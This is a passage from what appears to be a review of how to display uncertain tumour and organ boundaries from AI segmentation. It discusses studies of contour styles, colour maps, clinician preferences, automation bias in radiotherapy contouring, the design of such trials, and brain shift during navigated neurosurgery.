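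Expertise does not reliably protect people from misreading uncertainty. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which trained experts misinterpreted ordinary statistical error bars. Files, Oiknine and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice helps in *Practice with uncertainty integration improves performance on a qualitatively different task*. They asked 378 people recruited online to choose the best place to drop supplies on a three-dimensional map, given several uncertain estimates of the ideal spot. Those who had practised on a simpler version decided faster but no more accurately. The practice was brief, so the study is weak evidence about people with years of experience. Emergency managers may get little useful practice, since a single county rarely has a major hurricane.

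The same experiment also counts against always preferring sets of tracks or points to drawn outlines. Ellipses around each estimate worked at least as well as scattered points, probably because people had to combine several estimates into one location, and an ellipse makes the centre and spread of each one easy to see. The hurricane experiments asked about the risk at a particular place, where a line can mislead by putting that place on one side or the other. A surgeon deciding whether to cut at a given point faces a question more like the one in the hurricane experiments, but the surgeon knows the anatomy well and is looking at a patient's scan instead of a map of the Gulf.

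## Choosing how to draw an uncertain edge

Software can show an uncertain tumour edge by colouring the area, fading it, adding extra lines, drawing several possible outlines or putting a number beside the scan. Each method makes some facts easy to see and hides others, so the best choice depends on what the viewer has to decide.

### One tumour drawn three ways

Suppose a tumour lies against a vein on one side and ordinary brain tissue on the other. The invented figures below give the distances from the tumour's centre at which the probability of tumour falls to 95%, 50% and 5%.

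| | 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the brain | 14 mm | 15 mm | 16 mm |
| Towards the vein | 11 mm | 15 mm | 21 mm |

An ordinary outline follows the 50% line. That line is 15 mm from the centre on both sides, so the outline doesn't show that the vein side is much less certain.

Nested contours show all three lines. They lie within 2 mm of each other beside the brain and spread over 10 mm at the vein, so a surgeon can measure how uncertain the edge's position is in each place. But the labels are easy to misread. The 5% applies to each point on the outer line separately, so it does not mean there is a 95% chance that the whole tumour lies inside. Some viewers may also expect the line marked "95%" to be the widest, because a 95% range is usually wide and Unfold AI's confidence score rises as its contour grows. Labels such as "almost certainly tumour" and "tumour unlikely beyond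 here" would help.

A two-colour contour shows only the 50% line. The software might colour it red wherever the inner and outer lines are more than 5 mm apart and green elsewhere. A reviewer would see at once that the vein side needs checking, but not that the edge there could move 4 mm inwards or 6 mm outwards.

A colour overlay tints every voxel according to its probability of being tumour. The tumour would have a thin fringe beside the brain and a wide, gradual one at the vein. This display holds more information than the three lines, but readers have to match a tint to a legend to find a particular probability. If the tint also becomes more transparent as the probability falls, tissue with a 10% chance of being tumour almost disappears. A planner who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as overtreatment should treat everything above 10%, including tissue that this map barely shows.

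### Extra lines

In *Confidence Contours*, Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked thirty biology students to outline lung nodules on CT scans, using a single line for some images and a pair of lines for others. Each pair showed the annotator's own uncertainty, with the inner line enclosing what was definitely nodule and the outer line adding what was possibly nodule. A pair took 44 seconds on average and a single outline took 27, so one person drawing a pair needs less total time than two people drawing one outline each.

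The students agreed with each other more closely on the inner line than on a single outline, but no more closely on the outer line. When drawing a pair of lines, they also ruled out less of the area that another student included (12% of the combined area, compared with 16% for a single outline). Some drop was inevitable because the outer line enclosed 26% more area than a single outline, which puts it about 1.2 mm further out on a round nodule 20 mm across. A fairer comparison would be with a single outline widened by the same amount.

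The space between the lines was larger on images where the single outlines disagreed more (a correlation of 0.59), which is some evidence that it marked real doubt. Part of that correlation may be due to size, since a big nodule leaves more room for both a wide gap and disagreement. The lines also have no stated probability. "Possibly" might mean 5% to one annotator and 30% to another, so the outer line would need to be checked against known cases before anyone could treat it as a 5% line.

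Standard segmentation networks learned to produce pairs of outlines as well as they learned single outlines. Ye and colleagues showed five people with backgrounds in medical imaging a single outline, a pair and a continuous uncertainty map for the same nodules. The experts liked the pair when it was unclear whether an entire structure, such as a faint halo around a solid core, belonged to the nodule. A single outline was enough when there was no such structure. They struggled to decide where to draw an outline on the continuous map, and one doctor with no AI experience mistook it for a map of brightness in the scan. The researchers had picked the images with the most disagreement, which favours the pair, and they did not test whether the pair led to better diagnoses.

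Extra lines can also make people feel surer than they should. In *Evaluation of the uncertainty-awareness principle using a tumor detection scenario*, Maack, Hagen and Gillmann showed 12 people a brain scan, first plain and then with lines around areas that had similar levels of image uncertainty. The participants came from fields such as computer science, mechanical engineering and human biology. Their average certainty about the tumour's location rose from 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5, which the researchers took as an improvement. But they had deliberately chosen a tumour with no clear border and did not measure accuracy, so the extra certainty may have been overconfidence.

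Software can roughen the surface itself instead of adding lines. The method in *Point-based probabilistic surfaces to show surface uncertainty* (2004) draws a tumour as a cloud of points and moves each point off the surface by a distance proportional to the uncertainty there, so the surface looks more ragged where the edge is less certain. The paper compared the technique with colour coding in a preliminary study in which people estimated positions, a much simpler task than planning treatment. Viewers could also mistake the raggedness for the tumour's real shape, which matters in the lung, where spiky edges are a sign of cancer. Dashed or thinner lines avoid that problem, but they show only that a stretch of the edge is uncertain, not how uncertain it is.

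### Colour, transparency and blur

The most thorough tests of colour and transparency used maps of wildfire risk. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) asked people online to imagine living in a cabin near a fire. Each trial gave the chance that the fire would reach the cabin, and participants chose whether to stay or leave. A correct decision earned 5 cents, leaving cost 2 cents, and staying in a cabin that burned cost 10 cents. With these payments, leaving was the better choice at risks of 40% or more. Nine levels of risk, from 10–20% to 90–100%, appeared equally often, so leaving was best in two-thirds of trials.

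Participants saw the risk either as a sentence or on one of four kinds of map. They evacuated more often after reading the sentence than after seeing a map. They evacuated least often when the map used a transparent overlay that faded as the risk fell, even though its legend gave the same percentages. Changing the overlay from blue to orange made no difference. Drawing clear borders between the risk bands raised evacuation rates, but not to the level of the other maps.

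People may have trouble telling pale bands apart, or they may take pale to mean safe. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, tried to separate these explanations by reversing the colour scale. Without borders, people left in 57% of trials when darker meant riskier and in 63% when lighter meant riskier. With borders, the rates were 60% and 61%, which suggests that difficulty telling the bands apart was part of the problem. With the sentence, people left in 66% of trials, close to the two-thirds that the best strategy would produce, although an average can be right even when many individual decisions are wrong.

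The next experiment alternated dark and light bands so that anyone could tell them apart. People were still more likely to leave when the cabin was in a dark band, sometimes even when a lighter band had the higher stated risk. A dark background map reduced this bias but did not remove it. Medical scans are mostly dark, so the bias may be weaker there too, but the experiments did not include any scans. On a tumour map, the palest tint usually covers the outer zone, where a viewer might wrongly conclude that there is nothing to treat. Adding a solid line at the probability threshold for action is a simple precaution.

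*CSE442 Uncertainty*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, warns that viewers may misinterpret even intuitive cues for uncertainty, such as fuzziness. Blurring the edge of the hurricane cone did not bring students' forecasts closer to the experts'. Scans are also often blurred already, so a viewer may be unable to tell whether a soft edge comes from the scanner, the tissue or the display.

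A rainbow scale runs through several distinct hues, so its colours are easier to match to a legend than shades of one colour. But viewers see a sharp border where yellow turns to green, even if the probability changes smoothly there, and could easily mistake that border for the tumour's edge.

#### Palettes that hide doubtful values

A map sometimes has to show two quantities, such as the probability of tumour and how much several models disagree about it. With eight colours for probability and four degrees of fading for disagreement, the viewer has to tell 32 tints apart. Correll, Moritz and Heer, in *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, proposed using fewer colours as uncertainty grows. A palette might have eight colours where the models agree, then four, then two, and a single grey where they disagree most, for a total of 15. Two places with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 would look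 different if the models agreed about both, but the same if they disagreed widely.

In an online test, people using these palettes gave more weight to uncertainty in their decisions than people using ordinary two-variable maps. *Evaluating how Bayesian Weighting Influences Peoples' Takeaways in Map Visualizations* (2023) tested 300 people, each assigned one of three kinds of map. On some tasks, those with a suppressing palette did as well as or better than those with ordinary shaded maps. However, that palette faded places where the data were unsurprising, so the result does not directly concern uncertainty about a boundary.

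Such a palette discourages people from acting on a doubtful value, which is sensible when acting is the risky choice. Around a tumour, ignoring a doubtful area can be just as risky. If viewers take faint grey to mean nothing is there, as the wildfire results suggest they might, the palette would hide the places that most need a second look. A strong colour or pattern for "unknown" would be safer.

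### Several outlines, one after another

A hypothetical outcome plot shows possible outcomes one at a time, in quick succession. For a tumour, each frame would be one outline from a model that samples whole outlines. If a patch of vein wall is either all tumour or all healthy, each frame's outline would include all of it or none of it, which a heat map cannot show.

The closest test is the storm animation described earlier, which weakened the containment effect but also made people on the most likely path less willing to evacuate. Animation would also take up a surgeon's time. Twenty frames at half a second each take 10 seconds, so a tumour that spans 30 slices would take five minutes to view. Even then, the frames might leave out an unlikely but important possibility.

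Drawing all the outlines together is quicker, but viewers may give too much weight to any line that crosses the spot they care about, as students did with storm tracks.

### A number or a sentence

A number can give the chance that the planned line encloses the entire tumour, which no voxel map contains. However, it does not show where the edge is uncertain, and people can easily mistake what it refers to. "90% confidence" beside an outline could mean a 90% chance that all the tumour is inside, that 90% of the tumour is inside, or that the outline overlaps 90% with an expert's. The wording should state which is meant.

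The wildfire participants were more cautious with sentences than with maps, but this doesn't hold for every kind of picture. Matzen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which rows of icons led to more evacuations than numbers showing the same risk. The icons and numbers both gave a single probability, but the wildfire maps also showed where the cabin stood within a band, which may have changed how people judged the risk.

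### What clinicians say they prefer

In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues asked 16 radiation oncologists and radiation therapists to score ten mock-ups from 0 to 5. The two-colour contour scored highest, at 3.87. A single red or green light for a whole organ scored 3.23, and a contour coloured on a continuous scale scored 3.20. A percentage for the whole organ scored lowest, at 1.73. Many participants described themselves as having a "binary mind" and expected continuous displays to need more training.

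The groups tended to favour combining one light per organ with a two-colour contour for any organ marked red. This would save time, but it relies heavily on the green lights being right. *Designing a User Interface for Semi-Automatic Tumor Segmentation* (Ziegfeld, 2022) reports that staff at a hospital in Groningen outline about 25 healthy organs for each head and neck patient. If all 25 were green and each green outline had a 95% chance of being acceptable, each patient would have an average of 1.25 unacceptable outlines that nobody had been told to check.

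Some participants also suggested leaving the light green when the model is unsure but a correction would not affect the radiation dose. Green would then have two meanings, and a later change to the treatment plan could make the hidden uncertainty matter.

In *Probability maps for deep learning based head and neck tumor segmentation* (De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues, 2024), nine experts tried a prototype for outlining tumours. The radiation oncologists preferred a continuous rainbow scale and found it intuitive. They also liked a slider that let them pick a probability and get a single contour to edit.

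The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the nine experts were drawing a tumour, while the 16 staff were judging ways to check a finished outline. Radiation oncologists also regularly see rainbow colours on PET scans, which may be why the scale seems intuitive.

Neither result shows that the preferred display leads to better decisions. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues asked participants how much time they expected each mock-up to save, but no one corrected an outline with any of them. Some participants discussed the options as they scored, and some gave only zeros and fives, so the averages partly reflect a few strong opinions. People can also be wrong about how a display affects them. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists received a rainbow uncertainty map. Only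 one did not find it helpful, and that oncologist's ratings of the outlines and of their own confidence changed the most.

Staff preferences are still useful for ruling out displays, because busy staff will probably ignore one they dislike. Choosing among the rest requires a test that measures how many errors people catch, how many good outlines they make worse and how long they take.

### Offering boundaries to choose from

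A clinician using a heat map has to turn its colours into a new boundary, but the software could propose one instead. In the glioma framework of Hart and colleagues, the software suggests boundaries for small parts of the tumour, riskiest first, and merges those the clinician accepts into the outline. It limits the region for review to between 5% and 25% of the tumour's volume, depending on how irregular the outline is. If the outline is implausibly small or badly fragmented, the software prompts the clinician to redraw it completely, as it did for 36 of the 362 Texas patients.

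The median area for review was 11.3% of the tumour's volume, and the mean boundary error for the whole tumour fell from 5.82 to 4.76 mm. However, a program, not a clinician, replaced every flagged voxel with the correct label, so the result shows what a perfect reviewer could fix in the places the software chose. The program never used the suggested boundaries, so the result does not measure their quality. In a smaller comparison of 50 patients, most of the gain came from finding and removing implausible structures. Snapping the suggestions to visible edges slightly increased the mean error, from 6.71 to 6.85 mm.

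The worst error stayed at 109 mm. Hart and colleagues attribute it to the network drawing a tumour, with high confidence, in the wrong half of the brain, which the software did not flag. An uncertainty map would probably not reveal such an error either, because it would show the false tumour as certain.

Another option is to show two or three complete outlines, which suits cases where it is unclear whether to include a whole structure. If 12 of 20 sampled outlines leave out a lobe and 8 include it, the software can show one outline of each type, labeled with its share of the samples. A 50% line would leave the lobe out. However, the clinician may assume that one of the options must be right, or pick whichever comes first.

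Clinicians disagree about who should choose the outline. Most of the radiotherapy staff in the mock-up study liked the idea of alternative outlines but wanted the system to choose between them, because doing it themselves would waste time. Ziegfeld's interface instead lets clinicians compare contours at several thresholds and select the one that best matches their own view of the tumour. That keeps the expert in control, but clinicians can end up using the probability map just to draw the outline they already had in mind. Someone who picks the 20% contour because it looks right also implies, perhaps without meaning to, that missing tumour is four times as bad as overtreatment. The slider could display that ratio beside the percentage.

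### Matching the display to the decision

For the tumour beside the vein, nested lines are best for planning a cut, because the surgeon needs distances in millimetres and has time to study the lines. The two-colour contour suits a reviewer who must check many slices and only needs to know where to look.

None of the three drawings is ideal for a patient. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, a study of 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand, found that maps with graded zones from low to high hazard can increase the perceived threat. A patient might likewise take the 5% line to mean that the tumour reaches that far. It would be clearer to show a plain outline with a sentence such as "In about 8 of 10 patients like you, all the tumour would be inside this line." That figure has to come from counting earlier patients, because the three lines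 do not show it.

The pairings below are judgements based on this evidence, since none of these studies compared all the displays on one clinical task.

| Decision | Display | Time available | What the user needs to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a cut or margin | Lines at 95%, 50% and 5%, labelled in words | Minutes | Each probability applies to one point, not the whole tumour |
| Checking a finished outline | Two-colour contour | Seconds per slice | Where the cut-off lies and how often green is wrong |
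| Drawing a tumour with AI help | Colour map with a slider | Minutes | What each threshold implies about the cost of a miss |
| Deciding whether a doubtful lobe is tumour | Two or three complete outlines with their shares | A minute or two | All the options may be wrong |
| Talking with a patient | One outline and a sentence with counts | A few minutes | Nothing in advance |

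## Testing the display on its users: radiotherapy contouring

Radiotherapy is a good place to test uncertainty displays because clinicians there already routinely correct AI outlines. Software outlines the target and the healthy organs around it, and a clinician corrects the outlines slice by slice. The treatment team then plans a dose that covers the target and spares the organs. The target usually includes tissue that may contain cancer cells too sparse to show on a scan, so parts of its edge follow a guideline rather than a visible boundary.

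Most patients need contouring once, before treatment starts. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the team updates the outlines at each session while the patient lies on the treatment table. Saving a minute matters more there, and the clinician has less time to notice a mistake.

An uncertainty map could show clinicians where to check a contour more closely or where they can check it less. Checking less saves time, but it is safe only if the contour is correct where the map shows low uncertainty.

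### A map that seemed to save time

Rogowski and colleagues describe their study as the first to assess how such a map affects oncologists' corrections in a clinical setting. Four oncologists in Lund, Sweden, with 7 to 18 years' experience of outlining, corrected AI outlines of the prostate and rectum on MRI scans from 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with the option to overlay a coloured map showing how much ten versions of the model disagreed at each voxel.

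Three of the four oncologists worked faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes (15%), from 7.0 to 6.0 (14%) and from 6.0 to 4.0 (33%). The fourth estimated 7 minutes per patient in both rounds instead of timing the work, so the evidence for a saving comes from three people.

All four also changed less of the prostate outline in the second round. They edited half as many voxels as before where the ten versions disagreed least (a standard deviation below 0.1, on a scale up to 0.5). Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to doubtful areas, but the largest change was in these areas of low uncertainty. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

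The ratings were mixed. The researchers scored the change in ratings between the two rounds, with 0.5 meaning no change and higher scores meaning that ratings rose. Across the group, confidence in the final prostate outlines and the rated quality of the AI's rectum outlines both fell slightly (0.44 each). One oncologist rated the AI's prostate outlines higher with the map (0.63) and became slightly more confident. Another became clearly less confident about the prostate (0.35) and rated the rectum outlines lower (0.37). Lower confidence could be a benefit where the outlines were wrong, but the study couldn't check this because it compared corrections with the AI's outline, not with an independent reference.

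In one of the most striking cases, an oncologist's corrected prostate outline had a Dice score of 0.91 against the AI's in the first round and 0.98 in the second. In another patient's case, an oncologist extended the rectum outline in the second round into a highly uncertain area that the first-round correction had left out. The map probably influenced both decisions, but because of the same gap, these results don't show whether it improved them.

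At least one oncologist warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make necessary edits outside the coloured area. The study could not test this because all four participants were experienced.

### The same question with the order balanced

In the Lund study the map always came second, so its effect is mixed up with the effect of repeating the task. *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Six clinicians corrected outlines of the mesorectum, the fatty tissue around the rectum, for ten rectal cancer patients in two sessions, two months apart. In each session they had the map for five patients and not for the other five.

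The map made no visible difference to the time taken. ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's annual meeting, gives median times of 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 without. But between the first and second sessions, the median time fell 45%, from 6.2 minutes to 3.4, and the amount of editing fell 63%, from 3.0 cubic centimetres to 1.1.

Both drops are larger than the ones in Lund, so repetition alone could explain all of the earlier result. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude such an effect. It may have been weaker in their study, though, because each oncologist had already corrected 35 patients before the second round, and much of the learning would have happened by then. Repetition should also have reduced edits to the rectum, but they found no clear trend there. The Lund times could help settle this because each oncologist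 saw the patients in random order. If practice was the cause, times should already have been falling during the first round.

The study by Maruccio and colleagues is also too small to rule out a modest time saving. It included 60 corrections with the map and 60 without. If the reported spread of 3.3 minutes is a standard deviation and the corrections are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.2 minutes either way. Comparing each clinician's times with and without the map would narrow that range somewhat, but a saving of 0.7 or 1.0 minutes, as two of the Lund oncologists recorded, could still have gone undetected.

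The two studies also differed in what they showed the clinicians.

| | Rogowski and colleagues | Maruccio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and patients | 4 and 35 | 6 and 10 |
| Structures | Prostate and rectum | Mesorectum |
| Starting outline | Drawn by an AI model | Drawn by an expert, presented as AI |
| What the map showed | Disagreement among ten models | Disagreement among five experts |
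| Order | Map always second | Counterbalanced |
| Timing | Clinicians' own records | Screen recordings |

Maruccio and colleagues simulated their maps. Five experts had previously outlined the target in each patient. The researchers picked one outline at random, told the clinicians that an AI had drawn it, and made a map from the differences among all five. This rules out a meaningless map as an explanation for the lack of effect. However, a place where experts disagree may have several acceptable edges, which gives the clinician no reason to move the line. A real map might also mark blunders that no expert would make, such as an outline that runs into the wrong organ, and could save the most time by helping clinicians find them quickly.

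The starting outlines were good in both studies. In Lund, the median Dice score between the AI's outline and each oncologist's corrected version was 0.97 to 0.99, so there was little for an uncertainty map to improve. Clinicians in the later study thought maps might be useful for poor outlines if they came to trust them. They had little trust in the maps they saw and used them mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. In interviews, they said their editing was influenced more by workload, mood, memory and a tendency to stay close to the existing outline than by the maps.

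Three researchers worked on both studies. The second result has been slow to spread. Four months after it appeared, the review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) still presented time savings during correction as a benefit of showing uncertainty.

### Why fewer edits can mean two things

If the map did cause the Lund oncologists to edit less in low-uncertainty areas, they may have stopped making tiny changes that would not have affected treatment. They may also have stopped noticing mistakes there, which would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking.

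Counting edits cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the invented example below, clinicians review 1,000 stretches of outline that the model is confident about, 20 of which are wrong.

| | No map | Map, careful clinicians | Map, over-trusting clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stretches changed anyway (of 980) | 196 | 98 | 98 |
| Wrong stretches corrected (of 20) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
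| Total edits | 208 | 110 | 104 |

Edits fell by 47% among the careful clinicians and by 50% among the over-trusting ones. A hospital that looked only at total edits would see almost the same result for both groups, although the over-trusting clinicians missed 14 errors and the careful ones missed 8. To tell the groups apart, researchers have to know in advance which stretches of the contour are wrong.

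Some studies still treat a lack of edits as evidence of accuracy. *BAT-RM* (2026), which tested AI outlines for cervical cancer treatment, concludes that the model outlines the femoral heads, small bowel and body accurately because reviewers rarely edited them. The outlines may well be accurate, since these structures are mostly easy to see, but reviewers who hardly checked them would also have made few edits. The European imaging informatics guidance in *ESR Essentials* warns that automation bias may be the cause if a model's overlap score rises over time while correction time falls. The Lund oncologists showed a similar pattern with the prostate, although practice could also produce it.

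The distinction will matter more if software, rather than the clinician, decides which regions to edit. *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort* (Eek, van Aalst and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow for adaptive prostate treatment that leaves low-uncertainty regions unedited. Any error in those regions would then reach the dose plan unless another check caught it.

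A map that causes some automation bias could still be useful overall if enough of the errors lie in the areas it marks as doubtful. Suppose the share of errors that clinicians correct falls from 60% to 30% in confident areas, as in the example, but rises from 60% to 80% in doubtful areas. Clinicians then correct more errors in total only if over 60% of the errors lie in doubtful areas. That can't be assumed, because in Reitani's tests an entropy map flagged 60% of a single network's errors near the structure, which would be the break-even point.

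### What clinicians do with a wrong outline

Evidence from mammography shows how strong automation bias can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

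A clinician can partly correct an outline, whereas a suggested rating is either right or wrong. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how far physicians correct outlines. They searched 213 bladder cancer treatment sessions for places where two algorithms put the target's edge more than 5 mm apart. They chose 13 such places near bones or other landmarks, which let them work out where the edge really was. Thirteen physicians then corrected both algorithms' outlines and a third copied from the earlier outline. The physicians had no uncertainty map and did not know which method had produced each outline.

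In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started further from the true edge also finished further from it. The physicians did notice a difference, since they usually made larger changes to the worse outline. But on average about 70% of the original error remained, so an edge that started 10 mm out would end up about 7 mm out. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all of it. Physicians with more than two years' experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than less experienced physicians.

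Because the same physicians corrected the same places from different starting lines, the starting line must have influenced the result. It is less certain that they trusted the software too much. A physician who cannot see the edge clearly on the scan has little reason to move the line, whoever drew it. Having the physicians outline some scans from scratch would have shown how accurately they could locate the edge.

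In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the target by hand, without AI, on prostate CT scans, then corrected AI outlines for the same patients two months later. A panel of three specialists drew the reference outlines. The figures below are average Dice scores against that reference for 25 patients.

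| | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI outline before correction | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI outline after correction | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Outline drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both oncologists improved the AI's outlines, but the corrected outlines were still less accurate than the ones they drew unaided. Practice cannot explain this, because the AI-assisted round came second and should have benefited from it. The oncologists seem to have stayed too close to the AI's outlines, but the scores measure only closeness to the reference, so they do not directly show that the corrected outlines resembled the AI's more than the hand-drawn ones did.

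The differences of 0.04 and 0.03 are small and come from only two people using one program. The boundary distances are harder to interpret. The second oncologist's corrected outlines had a 95th-percentile distance of 11.8 mm from the reference, worse than the 9.7 mm for the uncorrected AI outlines. Staying too close to the AI's outlines would not explain that result. For the first oncologist, the paper reports a distance of 8.3 mm with a standard deviation across patients of only 0.1 mm. That is implausibly small compared with the standard deviation of 3.3 mm for the uncorrected AI outlines, and may be a reporting error.

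The study also shows why agreement between clinicians is a poor measure of success. In 15 of the patients, the overlap between the two oncologists' target outlines rose from 0.78 when they drew by hand to 0.89 with AI. Their outlines moved closer to each other but further from the reference, presumably because both oncologists had started from the same AI outline.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted outlines that were good enough. That would be a reasonable use of limited time if the remaining errors did not affect treatment. Checking this requires measuring how the errors change the radiation dose.

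### Designing a better test

To separate the effect of the map from that of practice, half the clinicians should use the map in the first session and half in the second. Suppose those who get the map second are 2.0 minutes faster in their second session, and those who get it first are 1.4 minutes faster in theirs. If the two effects add, practice saves 1.7 minutes and the map saves 0.3, but in the Lund design the map would have appeared to save all 2.0.

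Balancing the order does not remove every effect of one session on the next. Clinicians who have seen the map may remember which parts of a patient's outline were doubtful. They may also get better at drawing without it, since the physicians who tested Unfold AI drew better by hand after using it. Giving each clinician different patients in the two sessions avoids the memory problem, as long as every patient appears with the map for some clinicians and without it for others. Adding a group that never sees the map would help to reveal any improvement that carries over.

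Clinicians also need time to get used to the map before measurements start. Those in the Maruccio study did not trust it, so they may have shown neither the benefits nor the over-reliance that would develop after months of use. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, had two clinicians review slices in order of priority instead of from top to bottom. Both reported fatigue and confusion, and one partly returned to the usual order. A longer trial might have shown whether these problems would pass. Trainees should take part too, in a group large enough to analyse separately, because the warning about novices is still untested.

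#### Choosing the errors

The test outlines should include errors in both confident and doubtful areas, but these errors should be fairly infrequent, because clinicians who find one in every third outline will soon suspect them all. Real mistakes by the model are better than artificial ones. If researchers move a line by hand but keep the original map, the map's bright band will no longer follow the line, and clinicians may spot the error from the mismatch. Confident errors may be rare, so finding enough could mean searching hundreds of old cases, as Guberina and colleagues did.

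The reference must come from people who have not seen the AI's outline, or from a better source such as landmarks or tissue samples. A consensus of corrected outlines is inadequate. When Guberina and colleagues combined all 13 physicians' corrections, about 62% of the algorithm's error remained.

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test should include correct cases. Five physicists checked 20 automated prostate plans, four of which had the wrong safety margin around the target. Two physicists never commented on margins. The other three caught all four errors but also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 correct plans. Without the correct plans, those three would have had perfect scores. An uncertainty map could similarly make clinicians nervous enough to change good outlines.

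#### Measuring the effect on treatment

Contouring errors do more harm in some places than in others, and the clinicians who worked with Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues preferred to prioritize slices by clinical measures such as dose rather than by less familiar measures. Researchers testing the display should therefore plan a treatment on each corrected outline and calculate the dose to the reference target and the reference organs.

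Scoring a plan on the outline it was made for would hide the error. Court and colleagues found that the plans with the wrong margin met their target dose goals on the region used for planning. On the correct region, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the goal of 57 Gy.

Calculating the dose in the opposite direction can mislead as well. Arjmandi and colleagues took plans made for the reference outline and checked how well they covered the oncologists' outlines in nine patients for each. The plans covered the corrected AI outlines better than the hand-drawn ones, although the hand-drawn ones were more accurate. The AI had made the middle of the prostate too small, and a smaller target is easier to cover. When the team made a new plan for each outline, all of them met the hospital's criteria, but this mainly shows that a planner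 can cover whatever target the outline specifies.

Guberina and colleagues measured the dose to the tissue that the outline had wrongly left out. With a 3 mm margin, 5 of the 13 test areas received less than 95% of the prescribed dose before correction, and 3 still did after the physicians' combined corrections. A 7 mm margin reduced that to 1 but irradiated more healthy tissue. Guberina and colleagues recommend that margins allow for the errors that remain after review.

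#### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Guberina and colleagues set their main hypothesis before the analysis, predicting that the worse outline would stay worse in at least 65% of comparisons. They calculated that 130 comparisons would give them about a 93% chance of detecting this. Researchers testing an uncertainty map also need to set their main hypothesis in advance. Otherwise, they can pick whichever of time, editing or confidence happened to improve.

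A sensible rule would require that the map not lower the share of harmful errors corrected in confident areas by more than a stated amount, such as 10 percentage points. The map would also have to either cut review time by at least 10% or increase the share of harmful errors corrected in doubtful areas. An error would count as harmful if, left uncorrected, it would take the dose outside the hospital's limits. The 10-point limit is a judgement about safety, and a hospital that plans to skip reviewing confident areas altogether should set a smaller one.

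The safety part needs many more observations than either map study had. If clinicians normally correct 60% of confident errors, ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 300 chances to correct an error with the map and 300 without it. With those numbers, a harmless map has an 80% chance of passing, and a map that lowers the rate by the full 10 points has a 5% chance. Twenty clinicians who each saw 15 confident errors per condition would provide that many observations, but the study would need more because results from the same clinician tend to be similar. Ruling out a 5-point drop would take about four times as many.

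## Showing uncertain boundaries during an operation

A surgeon in the middle of an operation has less time to think than an oncologist, who can leave a doubtful outline, ask a colleague or undo an edit. The surgeon cannot undo a cut, and the boundary also moves because tissue changes shape during the operation.

A display can still help even if it only shows the surgeon where to stop and check. Suppose a patch beside a nerve tract has a 50% chance of being tumour, and cutting healthy tissue there does four times as much harm as leaving tumour behind. The surgeon should then cut only if the chance of tumour is above 80%, so should leave this patch, at an expected harm of 0.5 if leaving tumour counts as 1. A test that showed for certain whether the patch was tumour would let the surgeon avoid both mistakes, so it is worth doing if the test itself does less than 0.5 harm on the same scale.

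### Navigation and brain shift

Neuronavigation shows surgeons where their instrument is on a scan of the patient's head. Peterse (2022) describes the usual setup in *Visualization of Fiber Tract Uncertainty during Neurosurgery*. A clamp holds the head still while a tracker follows markers on the clamp and on the surgeon's instrument. Before the operation, staff trace the patient's skin with a pointer so that the software can match the head to the MRI scan, a step called registration. A monitor then shows three slices through the scan at the position of the instrument's tip.

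The match treats the head as rigid, which suits the skull but not the brain. *The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge* (2025) lists the causes of brain shift as loss of the fluid around the brain, gravity, swelling and removal of the tumour. The monitor keeps showing the old scan just as sharply, so the surgeon cannot tell from it that the match has got worse.

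Registration error is the distance between where the software places a point and where it really is. This error also affects any outline drawn on the scan. If the outline has an error of 2 mm and the registration an error of 5 mm, and the two are independent, the combined error is about 5.4 mm. Halving the outline's error would only reduce the total to about 5.1 mm. So late in an operation, a better segmentation model may help much less than a new measurement.

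Surgeons can use MRI to scan the brain during an operation, but *Mapping Resection Progress by Tool-Tip Tracking during Brain Tumor Surgery* notes that most hospitals can't afford the equipment and that scanning interrupts the operation. Ultrasound is easier to fit into the operation. In *Navigated Intraoperative 3D Ultrasound in Glioblastoma Surgery*, surgeons removed more tissue in one case in five because ultrasound revealed remaining tumour.

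Software can also bend the old scan to fit the new ultrasound images. If two features fail to line up, the software may have made a mistake, or the tissue may have moved or be gone. A map of registration uncertainty is meant to help surgeons tell which parts of the match to trust.

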